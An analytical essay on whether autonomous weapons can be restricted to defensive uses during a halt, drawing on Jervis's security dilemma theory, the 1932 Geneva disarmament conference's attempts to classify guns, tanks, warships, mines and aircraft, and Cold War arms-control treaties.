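# Can the offensive and defensive functions of autonomous weapons be separated?

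## What "offensive" and "defensive" mean, and what a halt would ask of a weapon

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department's directive on such weapons uses a very similar definition. The category includes both guns that shoot at missiles in the last seconds before they would hit a ship and drones that search an area for vehicles to strike. Many existing systems are operator-supervised, meaning the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An interceptor is a missile or drone built to destroy an object in flight. A swarm is a group of drones that use software to share information and divide tasks among themselves, so no person has to assign each drone its job.

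A halt is an agreed or ordered pause in which forces stop attacking but may still defend themselves. Soldiers can receive such an order in one sentence and fill in the rest from training and common sense. An autonomous weapon needs more explicit instructions. A defensive-only rule is an instruction, in an order, a treaty or software, that lets a weapon act only against incoming attacks. Such a rule would allow commanders to keep their missile defences on during a halt, which few would switch off because an enemy had promised to stop firing. But whoever writes the rule has to know what counts as defending, and soldiers, diplomats and scholars use "defensive" to mean several different things.

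### Four senses of one word

"Defensive" can describe a weapon's design, a single engagement, a campaign, or a state's aims. The same use of a weapon is often defensive in one of these senses and offensive in another, as in the Middle East war of October 1973.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel that month on two fronts. In the south, two Egyptian armies with more than 100,000 troops and 1,000 tanks crossed the Suez Canal and overwhelmed the Israeli line on the east bank, according to *Crossing under Fire*, a Marine Corps University study. Soviet-made surface-to-air missiles protected them from the Israeli air force. In his influential article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) treated these missiles as hard to classify. Anti-aircraft weapons "seem obviously defensive", he wrote, because they have to wait for the other side to come to them.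 But he thought Egypt could not have attacked without effective air defences over the battlefield.

For one of those missile crews, the weapon was defensive by design, because it could not take ground and was useless until an aircraft flew within range. The engagement was also defensive, since the crew was trying to stop an Israeli pilot from bombing Egyptian troops. But the campaign was an invasion. Whether Egypt's aims were offensive or defensive depends on the starting date. Israel had taken the east bank in the 1967 war, so an Egyptian could call the crossing the recovery of his own country's land, while anyone who took the front line of September 1973 as the status quo saw an attempt to overturn it. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) also distinguishes the aims of the two attackers: Syria tried to retake the Golan Heights in one stroke, while Egypt mainly wanted a political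 effect and planned a limited offensive to get it.

The reverse was true of the Israeli pilot. His bomber and his attack were offensive, but his purpose was defensive, since he was trying to repel an invasion.

A state could have defensive aims and still fight an offensive campaign long before missiles existed. Jervis cites the French Directory, the revolutionary government of 1799, which wanted only to protect France and the satellite states it already had. It concluded that only a military offensive would protect them, and France's neighbours had little reason to care that the motive was defensive.

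Riad Ashkar, in *The Syrian and Egyptian Campaigns*, concludes from the 1973 war that a surface-to-air missile is defensive when it protects a country's airspace and offensive when it covers a ground attack, just as a dug-in tank is defensive until it charges. The difference depends on the role the user intends. That is a fair description of war, but it makes a defensive-only rule hard to write, because sensors do not detect intentions. A weapon's software has the type, course and speed of an approaching object and the weapon's own position, which is enough to apply a rule about an engagement. It cannot determine whether nearby troops are holding a line or crossing one unless somebody supplies that information.

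If Egypt's missiles in 1973 had been restricted to firing at aircraft approaching a defended point, they would still have fired at much the same aircraft, because the defended points would have been the canal bridges and the troops around them.

### The security dilemma

Jervis wanted to explain why states that are all content with the status quo still arm against one another and sometimes fight. He attributed this to the security dilemma, in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but Britain before the First World War needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size inevitably threatened any country with colonies or overseas trade. When Germany built a powerful navy, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon.

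Two simple games show the incentives. In each of them two sides choose either to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), and a pair of letters gives a side's own choice first and the other side's second. Each side ranks the outcomes like this:

- Stag Hunt: CC > DC > DD > CD
- Prisoner's Dilemma: DC > CC > DD > CD

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the Stag Hunt, each side will cooperate if it expects the other to. In both games, the worst outcome for a side is CD, in which it cooperates and the other takes advantage. Jervis argues that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else.

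A halt fits these terms quite well. A side that stops attacking is cooperating, and if it stops alone with its defences off, it risks CD. If it keeps its defences running, CD is less terrible and stopping is easier to accept. This is probably the best argument for a defensive-only rule. But if the weapons that stay on are also useful for attack, leaving them on raises DC, the gain from cheating, and the rule may make the halt less stable than a full shutdown would.

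### Balance and differentiation

Whether the condition holds depends on the second of two variables in the theory. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is whether attacking or defending is easier at a given time. Jervis divides this into two questions. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack, which mostly affects arms races. The other is whether it is better to strike first with the forces both sides already have or to absorb the blow, which affects whether a crisis turns into a war. In the 1973 war, missiles costing about $20,000 each destroyed tanks worth half a million dollars and aircraft worth several million, which at first suggested that defence had regained the advantage. After later studies of the war, Jervis was unwilling to say whether it had.

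The second variable is differentiation, or how far defensive weapons and postures can be told apart from offensive ones. Where the weapons that protect a state give it no capability for attack, it can make itself safer without making others less safe, and the basic postulate of the security dilemma no longer holds. Jervis considers this much more important than an advantage for the defence, which can only ease the dilemma, while differentiation "comes close to abolishing it". Peaceful states could recognise one another by the weapons they buy. They would also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor would first have to acquire and deploy offensive weapons. And they could agree to ban those weapons, as governments tried and failed to do at Geneva in 1932.

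The two variables together produce four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | First world: doubly dangerous. Attack is the best protection, and peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors. | Second world: the dilemma remains, but states with reasonable demands may all be fairly secure. |
| **The postures differ** | Third world: no security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning. | Fourth world: doubly stable. |

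Europe before 1914 came close to the first world, partly because leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis thinks most of history looks like the second world. Fortifications usually make defending easier than attacking, but states supplement them with armies and mobile guns, which can also support an attack.

Arguments about new weapons tend to concern the balance, for instance whether cheap drones have made tanks obsolete, but a halt depends on differentiation. In the second world, an attacker would usually fail or suffer heavy losses, but an order to stop attacking and keep defending would be almost impossible to translate into settings because every weapon serves both purposes. In the third world, attackers have the advantage, so both sides have a motive to break the halt, but everyone knows which weapons to switch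 off. The balance affects whether the parties will want to respect a line between attack and defence, but they can't use it to decide where to draw that line.

Jervis concedes that no simple definition separates offensive weapons from defensive ones, and that in many cases no judgement is possible. His test for a purely defensive weapon is whether it can keep the other side out without being able to enter the other side's territory. Forts and fixed guns pass, and so does a railway gauge that a neighbour's trains cannot use. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could shoot at a pursuer but could not start a fight. Few weapons can be limited to defence so clearly. Anti-aircraft missiles fall in between because they can move forward with the troops, although their short range makes them more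 useful to a defender on the whole.

The same article gives a subtler test for weapons that both sides want, which is to ask who would still want the weapon if the enemy had none. Tanks led the German breakthrough in France in 1940, and a concentrated French armoured reserve might have stopped it. But Germany would have needed tanks to get through the French lines even if France had none, while France needed them only because Germany had them. By this test, the tank leans towards offence. The test can help decide which weapons to ban in peacetime, but it is less useful in the middle of a war, when both sides already have tanks and a halt has to govern how crews use them.

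### The objection that only uses can be classed

Many scholars think it is a mistake to classify weapons as offensive or defensive, because that depends on how they are used. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, puts this objection first in what he calls the "standard litany of criticisms", and lists Jack Levy and John Mearsheimer among the leading critics. He defends the theory, but agrees that weapons are often difficult to classify. He says the theory does not depend on classifying them.

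This is because Lynn-Jones defines the balance as the amount that a state must invest in offence to offset an adversary's investment in defence. To show that such a number could exist, he imagines an annual exercise at the US Army's training centre at Fort Irwin in California. The defending commander gets a fixed sum, buys the weapons and troops that seem best at current prices, and has to hold a position. The organisers raise the attacking commander's budget each round until the attackers win a set share of the time, say 70 percent. The budget the attackers needed is the measure. Nobody has to label weapons as offensive or defensive, and the defender can buy tanks just as the attacker can buy anti-aircraft missiles.

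Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann gave a similar answer in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998). They define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. They measure it for a particular pair of states, and they count geography, nationalism and how much conquered resources help a conqueror take more, as well as technology. Tanks can appear on both sides of the ratio, and their effect on the balance depends on whether they raise or lower the attacker's costs. Lynn-Jones reports that critics have complained that this definition mixes the balance up with power and military skill, but it avoids the need to classify each weapon as offensive or defensive.

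Both replies keep the balance but give up differentiation. That may be a good trade in a theory about the causes of war, but it doesn't help with a halt. The rules of a halt have to specify what a particular launcher may shoot at, and a cost ratio between two states can't determine that.

The objection is weaker than it appears, because some equipment is so much more useful for one purpose that it can safely be labeled offensive or defensive in practice. Lynn-Jones, crediting the political scientist George Quester, gives the example of bridging equipment, which is mainly useful for getting an attacking army across rivers in enemy territory. Egypt needed bridges as well as missiles for its 1973 crossing, and a ban on moving bridges up to the canal would have hindered the attack without weakening Cairo's defense against bombers. More importantly, if only uses can be classed as offensive or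 defensive, a rule can try to govern uses, provided that somebody can observe them. Several narrower questions with factual answers then replace the vague question of whether a weapon is defensive.

Offensive realists, who expect states to seize chances to expand, raise a different worry. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes their view that a state cannot credibly signal peaceful intent through its military posture, because an aggressor also has reasons to look harmless. This matters less for a halt of days or weeks than for a long peace, because the parties to a halt already assume the worst about each other's intentions. They need to know how long the other side would take to turn a harmless posture into a dangerous one.

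### Five questions, worked on an air-defence battery

Five properties of a weapon cover most of what people want to know when they ask whether it is defensive:

- Target class: the kinds of object that it is able or permitted to engage, such as drones, aircraft, ships or vehicles.
- Reach: how far into the other side's territory it can act from where it stands.
- Trigger: the event that must occur before it may fire, such as an object approaching a defended point.
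- Conversion time: how long it takes to turn the weapon from a defensive use to an offensive one.
- Enabling effect: what the weapon lets other forces do.

An imaginary air-defence battery has a radar, a command vehicle and several truck-mounted launchers, with missiles that fly 100 kilometres. Its target class is aircraft, drones and perhaps other missiles. These targets are all in the air, but some air-defence missiles also have a surface mode, which lets a crew fire them at ships or targets on land.

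How far an air-defence battery reaches into the other side's airspace depends on where it is placed. Ignoring the angle of fire, its reach is the missile's range minus the battery's distance from the front line. If the missile has a range of 100 kilometres, a battery 100 kilometres behind the line covers only its own side. With the same missile, a battery 20 kilometres behind the line covers 80 kilometres of the other side's airspace and could shoot down a transport plane over that plane's own country, at least if the plane were flying high enough for the radar to detect it.

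A strict trigger can take away some of this reach. The transport plane is in danger if the crew may fire at any hostile aircraft in range, but not if they may fire only at aircraft that have crossed the line. However, the stricter trigger also weakens the defense, because a bomber can release a long-range missile without crossing, and the crew has to let it do so and then try to hit the missile.

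Conversion time differs among these properties. Driving the battery forward from 100 kilometres to 20 would take two hours at 40 kilometres an hour, plus the time to pack up and set up again, and the other side might well see it. Changing the trigger could take seconds if it is a software setting, and nobody outside the command vehicle would know. Adding a target class might require months of engineering, or none if the missile already has a surface mode. The other side has to plan around the fastest of these changes, which is also the hardest to see.

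The remaining problem is the enabling effect, in which defences make it easier to attack, as in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Drawing on the Israeli general and historian Chaim Herzog, CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, notes that Arab leaders feared their aircraft could not match Israel's outside the range of their air-defence missiles. The missiles' range therefore set the area in which an Egyptian ground force could fight with some protection from air attack. Even immobile defences can have this effect. According to Churchill, whom Jervis cites, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once German fortifications could keep the French army out. Forts in the Rhineland would free Germany to act elsewhere.

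How much the imaginary battery protects an advance depends on the wording of its firing rule. If the rule allows fire at any aircraft approaching a defended unit, a brigade stays protected as it advances, and each shot still counts as defence. If the rule allows fire only at aircraft on the battery's own side of a fixed line, the brigade is exposed once it crosses that line. On the Suez front, with the canal as the line, the second rule would have forbidden Egyptian crews to fire at Israeli aircraft over the east bank, where their army was heading.

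Even with a fixed line, the battery can protect artillery that shells the other side all day from its own side, or a brigade that assembles there for an attack. No setting on the battery will stop the shelling or the attack, so a halt would need separate orders for the artillery and the brigade.

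## The Geneva disarmament conference of 1932

In February 1932 more than fifty governments sent delegations to Geneva for the Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments, which the League of Nations had spent six years preparing. The Treaty of Versailles had stripped Germany of military aircraft, submarines and other arms after the First World War, and Germany now demanded equal rights. France, which Germany had invaded twice since 1870, would not reduce its forces without promises of help from Britain and the United States, as Davies (2004) recounts in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*.

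A ban on offensive weapons seemed to offer a way around the dispute between France and Germany. The German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, offered to keep the Versailles limits on such weapons if every other country accepted them too. Germany would then have been able to defend itself but not invade France. But the countries at the conference first had to agree on which weapons were offensive.

### From a list of weapons to a principle

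On 11 April Hugh Gibson, the acting head of the American delegation, proposed to abolish aggressive weapons. According to the summaries in the State Department's *List of Papers*, his government had settled on a list nine days earlier: tanks, mobile land guns with a bore wider than 155 mm, and all poison gas. The French attacked the plan the day after Gibson proposed it.

Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, then drafted a resolution that named no weapons. Simon showed the text in a lobby to an Irish delegate, who described the exchange in *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)* (Lester, 1932). The British wanted to mark some progress while avoiding the fate of the American plan. Their draft approved only a principle, "without prejudice" to other proposals, so Lester thought France might accept it. France and the states under its influence still held out, and Lester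 reported the next day that a Romanian counter-resolution had delayed the vote.

On 22 April the General Commission, the main committee of the conference, adopted an amended version. It approved "qualitative disarmament", which means banning all states from possessing or using certain classes of weapon, rather than limiting how many each state may have. The amendment allowed states to "internationalise" a weapon instead of banning it, which left room for the French idea of handing heavy arms to the League.

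Another resolution, adopted the same day, told the technical commissions how to choose. Rutgers (1932), in *Report to the General Commission*, written for the committee on gas and germ weapons, splits it into three criteria. The commissions were to look for weapons that were:

- the most specifically offensive in character,
- the most efficacious against national defence, or
- the most threatening to civilians.

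A weapon had to meet only one of these criteria, because they were joined by "or". The Land Commission merged the first two because they were so hard to tell apart. The Naval Commission disagreed over the word "offensive". Some members wanted to judge a weapon by whether it would help a sudden invader more than it helped the victim. Others replied that every warship is offensive when an aggressor uses it and defensive when the victim does, so only states, not ships, could be classed as offensive or defensive.

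The naval delegates eventually asked instead which weapons were most likely to bring rapid success to a state that adopted a policy of aggression, or that simply undertook an offensive operation. The new question did not produce agreement, but it was an improvement. A weapon could now be listed even if it was also useful for defence, and experts could at least use figures to argue about speed.

### Guns, tanks and forts

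The Land Commission agreed unanimously that all artillery can serve either attack or defence, and that a gun becomes more offensive as its power and range increase. It therefore looked for a threshold based on what a gun can destroy. Its experts reported that breaking a fort with about two metres of concrete required a calibre above 320 mm and a shell of more than 500 kg. About 250 mm and 200 kg were enough for one metre of concrete. The delegates accepted that guns of this size were the most threatening to national defence.

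The delegations could not agree about guns between 100 and 250 mm. A gun of about 150 mm, a very common calibre, could wreck most trenches and field works, whether invaders or defenders were sheltering in them. One group of delegations drew the line at about 100 mm, another at 155 mm and another at 220 mm. Some thought that guns in this range helped national defence more than they threatened it. Germany interpreted "about 100 mm" to include everything from 77 mm up.

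General van Tuinen, a Dutch expert, gave the best argument for any of these numbers. Concrete takes four or five weeks to harden, so an army that has just invaded cannot shelter behind it. Any concrete on the battlefield would therefore belong to the defender, and only the invader would need guns that could break it. He proposed a limit of 155 mm, with shells of 45 kg.

The argument holds for about the first month of a war. After that, the invader has built concrete fortifications too, and the country that lost the ground needs bigger guns to retake it. Jervis's theory depends on distinguishing offensive from defensive weapons, but he lists recovering lost territory among the reasons a peaceful state may want offensive arms.

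The experts judged the danger to civilians by how far a gun could fire, since a gun that can fire past the far edge of the battlefield is more likely to hit towns. They assumed that a gun stands back from the enemy's front line by at least a tenth of its range, so hitting a target 50 km beyond that line requires a range of about 56 km. By their figures, only guns with a calibre above 105 mm could reach 15 km beyond the front, and only those above 200 mm could reach 25 km.

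The delegations disagreed about the depth of a battlefield. Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union and three others put it at 15 to 20 km on either side. Eighteen delegations, including Britain, France and the United States, would accept 50 km if the battlefield included motorised reserves and ammunition depots. A deeper battlefield let a state justify longer-range guns as purely military weapons.

All of these limits applied to mobile guns, and the US War Department was "unalterably opposed" to any limit on the calibre of coastal guns. A gun cannot advance while it is fixed in a fort, but the experts found that fixed and mobile guns were generally interchangeable. Moving a gun out of a fort would take a few hours if the owner had a mobile mount in store, and two or three months if an industrial country had prepared nothing. A treaty that exempted fixed guns would therefore have had to count the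 mounts as well.

Tanks were even harder to classify. A large group of delegations wanted to list every type as offensive, because tanks made a surprise attack so much more dangerous. Another group sorted them by weight, since heavier tanks could cross wider trenches, and Britain proposed 25 tons as the limit. According to British figures, a tank of about 35 tons could cross a gap of 2.4 to 3 metres and a 16-ton tank a gap of 2.2 metres, but a tank below 10 tons could manage only 1.5 metres. This group saw light tanks as scouts and medium tanks as a reserve for counter-attacks. But the experts' joint reply recorded a claim that tanks of only 7 tons had been effective against strongly organised positions.

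France drew the line between offensive and defensive tanks at 70 tons. It argued that only a tank of at least that weight could survive a fort's guns, and that no tank then being considered for field armies could attack even a medium-sized fort. A ban on tanks of 70 tons or more would not have required those armies to give up any tank they had or were considering.

The French did have a technical case. A defender can site anti-tank guns in advance, while an attacker has to bring them along, so tanks threaten attacking troops more than defending ones. The French also pointed out that very heavy tanks, which could hardly leave the ground prepared for them, made good mobile forts for plugging a breach. If so, a tank's weight is a poor guide to its purpose, and it is odd to call only the heaviest tanks offensive. Gibson remarked in a telegram to Washington on 31 May that the French speech did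 not match what he knew of the French position.

A country could have used its factories to evade any of these limits. The Land Commission's experts estimated that, under favourable circumstances, a country could begin producing improvised tanks in quantity within three weeks, and armoured cars within a week or ten days. A converted tractor would be less efficient than a proper tank, and without a turret it could not fire in all directions. Poland wanted any ban on tanks to cover the conversion of tractors and the use of tractor factories. Some delegations thought the danger from tractors was highly exaggerated, and Italy denied that anyone could estimate even approximately how soon production could begin. If the experts' estimate was roughly right, a ban on tanks would have given a country's neighbours about three weeks of warning, provided they were watching the factories.

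The delegates disagreed even about whether forts were defensive. Germany wanted to class a fortress as offensive if its guns could fire across the frontier and troops could quickly cross from it. Belgium answered that a fortress is almost useless to an invader, so a state with aggressive plans will spend nearly all its money on its field army. Spain accepted that forts are defensive in themselves, but added that they let a state hold one sector with few men and mass the rest elsewhere. In 1936, Germany's foreign minister expected the Rhineland forts to have the same effect. The British observed that the German proposal was really about where a state may station troops and guns. The commission passed the papers on without ruling on the question.

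### Warships

The naval delegates tried to write a common text on each type of ship and failed, so the Naval Commission submitted a series of opposed statements. The larger powers answered the question of whether a type was "specifically offensive" as follows:

| | Capital ships (battleships) | Aircraft carriers | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | No | No | Yes |
| **Britain** | No | Not in themselves | No, but most threatening to civilians |
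| **Japan** | No | Yes | No |
| **France** | Above a certain size | No | No |
| **Italy** | Yes | Yes | Only in a world without capital ships |
| **Soviet Union** | Above 10,000 tons with guns over 12 inches | Yes | Yes |
| **Germany** | Above 10,000 tons with guns over 11 inches | Yes | Yes, citing Versailles |

Britain described the aircraft carrier as a floating aerodrome that could not attack anything by itself, so whether it was offensive had to depend on the aircraft aboard. The Americans stressed its value for scouting, and thought its few aircraft would be ineffective against a coast with its own air force. Fifteen other delegations replied that a carrier lets aircraft bomb targets that would otherwise be out of range. They added that removing the bombers would not help much, because most reconnaissance aircraft could also drop bombs over such short distances. Japan pointed out that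 a country can defend its own coast more cheaply from airfields on land. This was a good argument, because it rests on what a buyer with purely defensive aims would choose.

The Americans argued that aggression typically involves secret preparation and sudden attack, and that the submarine suits both better than any other naval weapon. France and five smaller states called the submarine indispensable to the defence of certain powers, and Japan noted that it can strike only when an enemy ship comes close. Britain objected to its use against merchant ships. A submarine has no room for a crew to take over a captured ship, or for most of the people aboard a ship it sinks, so its captain has to release the ship or break the rules. The submarine's defenders answered that captains in the First World War had followed instructions, and that the instructions were a political matter.

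Denmark, Sweden and six other delegations thought that large submarines were offensive and small ones mainly defensive. Spain suggested drawing the line at 1,000 tons, and Portugal at 1,200. Japan said that size made no difference, and that its own submarines should not be limited to less than 2,000 tons.

Italy and China argued that a country needs submarines to defend itself against battleships, but that the submarine would become an offensive weapon if battleships disappeared. On this view, no one can label a type of ship offensive or defensive without knowing what else is in both fleets.

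Geography partly explains why delegations classified the same weapons differently. According to Jervis, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one under the naval agreements of 1922, but could build unlimited submarines and other light craft until 1930 to weaken an American fleet crossing the Pacific. At Geneva, Japan's delegates classified the submarine as defensive and the carrier as offensive. The American delegates, whose fleet would have been making the crossing, took the opposite view.

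### Contact mines

A contact mine is a crude autonomous weapon. Once laid, it explodes against any hull that strikes it, without anyone deciding whether that hull should be a target. Several delegates at Geneva thought the essential difference between mines and other naval weapons was that mines "entirely escape the control" of the people who lay them.

Governments had written rules for this problem 25 years earlier. The text of the eighth Hague Convention of 1907 printed by the State Department requires an unanchored mine to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target. When belligerents stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone, but they may wait until military needs permit.

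These rules limit how long a mine can act without supervision, without classing it as offensive or defensive, and an engineer can test whether a particular model complies. Another rule in the convention depends on the purpose of the mines. It forbids laying them off an enemy's coast if their "sole object" is to intercept commercial shipping, so a navy could escape it by naming any second purpose.

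The convention had other gaps. States without suitable mines promised only to convert their stock "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every belligerent was a party. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, and it does not cover modern influence mines, which a ship can set off without contact. It has nevertheless influenced customary law. The Naval Commission noted in 1932 that the rules had not prevented the deaths of many non-combatants in the First World War.

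The commission's own idea was to classify mines by location. Several delegations regarded mines inside a coastal zone as definitely defensive and mines beyond it as specifically offensive. This makes sense for an anchored mine, because its trigger is always the same and it can't distinguish one ship from another. Its reach is limited to the spot where it lies, so location is nearly all that distinguishes a harbour defence from a blockade.

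The commission also agreed that mines outside the zone were very dangerous to non-combatants, a greater level of agreement than it had reached on any ship. It did not agree on the width of the zone. France and Romania suggested the gun range of modern ships, which Germany thought too wide to protect civilians. Britain wanted the text to say "open sea" instead. Britain, the United States, Italy and Argentina considered mines in the open sea a very effective defence against submarines, and would recommend banning them only if submarines were banned too.

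### Aircraft

Germany proposed a motion that all military aviation met all three criteria. Its delegates argued that every military aircraft is offensive to a country with no anti-aircraft defences. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reports that, in a heated debate, the German delegate recalled that the Treaty of Versailles had abolished his country's military aviation because of its aggressive nature. The Air Commission rejected the motion by 22 votes to 7. Austria, Bulgaria, China, Hungary, Turkey and the Soviet Union voted with Germany.

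Some delegates hoped to single out bombers. The Air Commission agreed unanimously that aerial bombing was a grave threat to civilians, but concluded that bombers "cannot simply be designated by name". In several important countries, the same aeroplanes served in both bombing and scouting units.

The commission then tried measurement. An aircraft's power to attack depends on whether it can get to its target and on its useful load, meaning everything it can carry beyond its own unladen weight. A technical study set out the loads that different missions required:

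| Mission | Useful load |
|---|---|
| Bombing troops and convoys on the battlefield | 1,200 to 3,000 kg |
| Long-range scouting, with a crew of at least five | 3,000 to 6,500 kg |
| Defending a coast against warships | at least 4,500 to 5,000 kg |
| Serious damage to permanent fortifications | 5,000 to 6,000 kg |
| Attacking cities with gas or incendiary bombs | any load at all |

On these figures, a limit of 3,000 kg would have grounded the long-range scouts and coastal defenders while leaving an invader the bombers that attack troops, and no limit would have protected cities. Some caution is warranted, because the study grew out of a French questionnaire and a French draft reply, and France used the results to argue that no clear dividing line existed. Twelve delegations voted against including the study, and Italy said the study's figures would mislead the General Commission.

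A group of seven smaller states, including Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden, instead examined a large number of aeroplanes then in service and found two limits. Almost every aeroplane with an unladen weight above about 1,500 to 1,600 kg met all three criteria. No aeroplane that stayed within 600 kg, 200 horsepower and 25 square metres of wing met them. The group could find no simple rule for aeroplanes between these limits. This seems to be the most careful classification in the 1932 reports, partly because its proposers admitted to a grey zone. One weakness, which 21 delegations pointed out in the wider debate, was that a stronger engine or a different wing lets an aeroplane of the same unladen weight carry much more.

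The technical study classed pursuit aircraft, the fighters that served as interceptors at the time, as offensive when they helped an aggressor's bombers and defensive when they fought an aggressor. To apply this distinction, an observer would have to know who had started the war. Weight and engine power would not help, and neither would the type of target, because a pilot escorting bombers and a pilot protecting a city both shoot at aircraft.

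### Gas and incendiary shells

The committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons had much less trouble. Most of its members thought that gas was specifically offensive, but others believed that it could be equally effective in attack and defence. Rutgers reports that the committee saw no point in discussing this. Meeting one criterion was enough, and everyone agreed that gas met the third, the threat to civilians, because nobody can control it after its release and it may drift a long way.

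The definition also avoided the kind of threshold on which the Land Commission had failed to agree, by covering every substance that harms people or animals, however mildly, including tear gas when used in war. The committee feared that a list of milder, permitted gases would be hard to police and would lead to false accusations made in good faith. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of gas, although several states had yet to ratify it. The Soviet delegation complained that the committee had mostly repeated the protocol and had done little about peacetime preparations for gas warfare.

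The same committee listed incendiary projectiles as a particularly grave menace to civilians, but it exempted those built for firing at aircraft and "used exclusively for that purpose". Incendiary ammunition worked especially well against aircraft, so a complete ban would have given aircraft a considerable advantage. The exemption could lapse if the conference abolished military aircraft.

This comes close to a defensive-only rule. It has a condition on design, which an inspector could check in a depot, and a condition on use, which could be checked only in wartime and probably after the event. The committee set aside the question of how to enforce either. The condition on use restricts the target class to aircraft but does not limit reach or trigger. A gunner covering an invasion could therefore fire incendiary shells at the defender's aircraft, over the defender's own country, and still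 comply.

### Unsound distinction or national interest

One explanation for these results is that the distinction the delegates were looking for does not exist. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks of the period, thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was facing. The French foreign minister held that one could only inquire into the intentions of the country concerned. Jervis, who quotes both men, regards the negotiators' long and unsuccessful efforts as some evidence for their view. He also allows that the efforts may have failed because states are not always willing to make others secure.

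The American delegation blamed political preoccupations for the tank experts' failure to agree on definitions. In a telegram of 31 May, Gibson reported this as the view of a Colonel Strong, who had sat with the experts. The defeated powers wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties denied them. France did not want limits on any kind of mechanised warfare. Britain feared for its lighter fighting vehicles and supply trucks, and Poland and Bulgaria feared losing a means of defence against the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegation, which agreed with the Americans on little else about land weapons, said in a footnote to the land report that the experts were only expressing the wishes of their delegations.

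Gibson was not a neutral witness, since his own delegation wanted tanks abolished. His instructions were also as self-interested as any other delegation's, because the United States had a small army and a large navy. According to the State Department's summaries, Washington would give up bombers only if submarines were given up too, and it told him to discourage any attempt to treat naval and air weapons like land weapons.

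Both explanations seem right, but about different weapons. Guns and tanks vary by degree, so a calibre limit of 100 mm or 155 mm is arbitrary, but like a speed limit, it can still work if everyone accepts it. Governments' interests explain why they did not agree on one. Britain's complete draft treaty of March 1933 limited mobile guns to four inches, or about 100 mm, and tanks to 16 tons, well below the 25 tons Britain had proposed ten months before. The draft was a half-hearted effort. Davies quotes Foreign Office officials who called it a demonstration "for internal consumption", and it still allowed bombing for "policing" purposes. But it shows that governments could set a numerical limit when they wanted one, and negotiators in Ukraine later used calibre limits as well.

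If one aeroplane can serve as both bomber and scout, or if a fighter's role depends on who began the war, even delegates who set aside their countries' interests would have struggled to classify aircraft as offensive or defensive. The delegations most opposed to one another also agreed that all artillery and nearly all naval weapons can serve both purposes, and it is hard to see what they would have gained by inventing this.

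Neither explanation accounts for the collapse of the whole conference. The conference required unanimity, so a text could go only as far as "the last straggler" would accept, as Gibson (1932) put it in *Address Delivered by Mr. Hugh S. Gibson*. In July he told the delegates that a large group of them would now abolish bombers but that certain states still had difficulties. In Davies's account, the talks broke down over German equality and French security. Germany left for good in October 1933, nine months after Hitler became chancellor, and the conference adjourned for the last time in June 1934 without a treaty.

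## Cold War treaties on tanks, missile interceptors and launchers

Cold War negotiators mostly avoided deciding which weapons were offensive, the question that had divided the delegates at Geneva. They wrote rules about facts that a satellite or an inspector could check, such as how many tanks stood in a region or what kind of target a missile had been tested against. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 limited how many major weapons each alliance could have and where it could keep them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile interceptors, a defensive weapon. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles but exempted interceptors.

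### Ceilings instead of labels

In the 1980s NATO planners worried that the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies could invade West Germany with little warning, using the tank armies they already kept in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Sixteen NATO members and six Warsaw Pact states signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990. Its preamble, which Valka.cz's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* reproduces, gives high priority to eliminating "the capability for launching surprise attack". No article defines an offensive weapon. The treaty instead set equal ceilings for the two alliances on five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. RFE/RL (2023) summarises the main limits, and the treaty added a lower one for any single country:

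| | Each alliance | Of these, in active units | Any one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battle tanks** | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| **Armoured combat vehicles** | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| **Artillery pieces** | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| **Combat aircraft** | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 |
| **Attack helicopters** | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 |

The negotiators still needed thresholds, and theirs were close to some of those proposed in 1932. A battle tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 mm that could turn full circle. Guns counted as artillery if their calibre was at least 100 mm. Such thresholds are easier to accept in a ceiling than in a ban. A gun just above the threshold only used up one place in a country's quota, so the government could keep it without proving that it was harmless.

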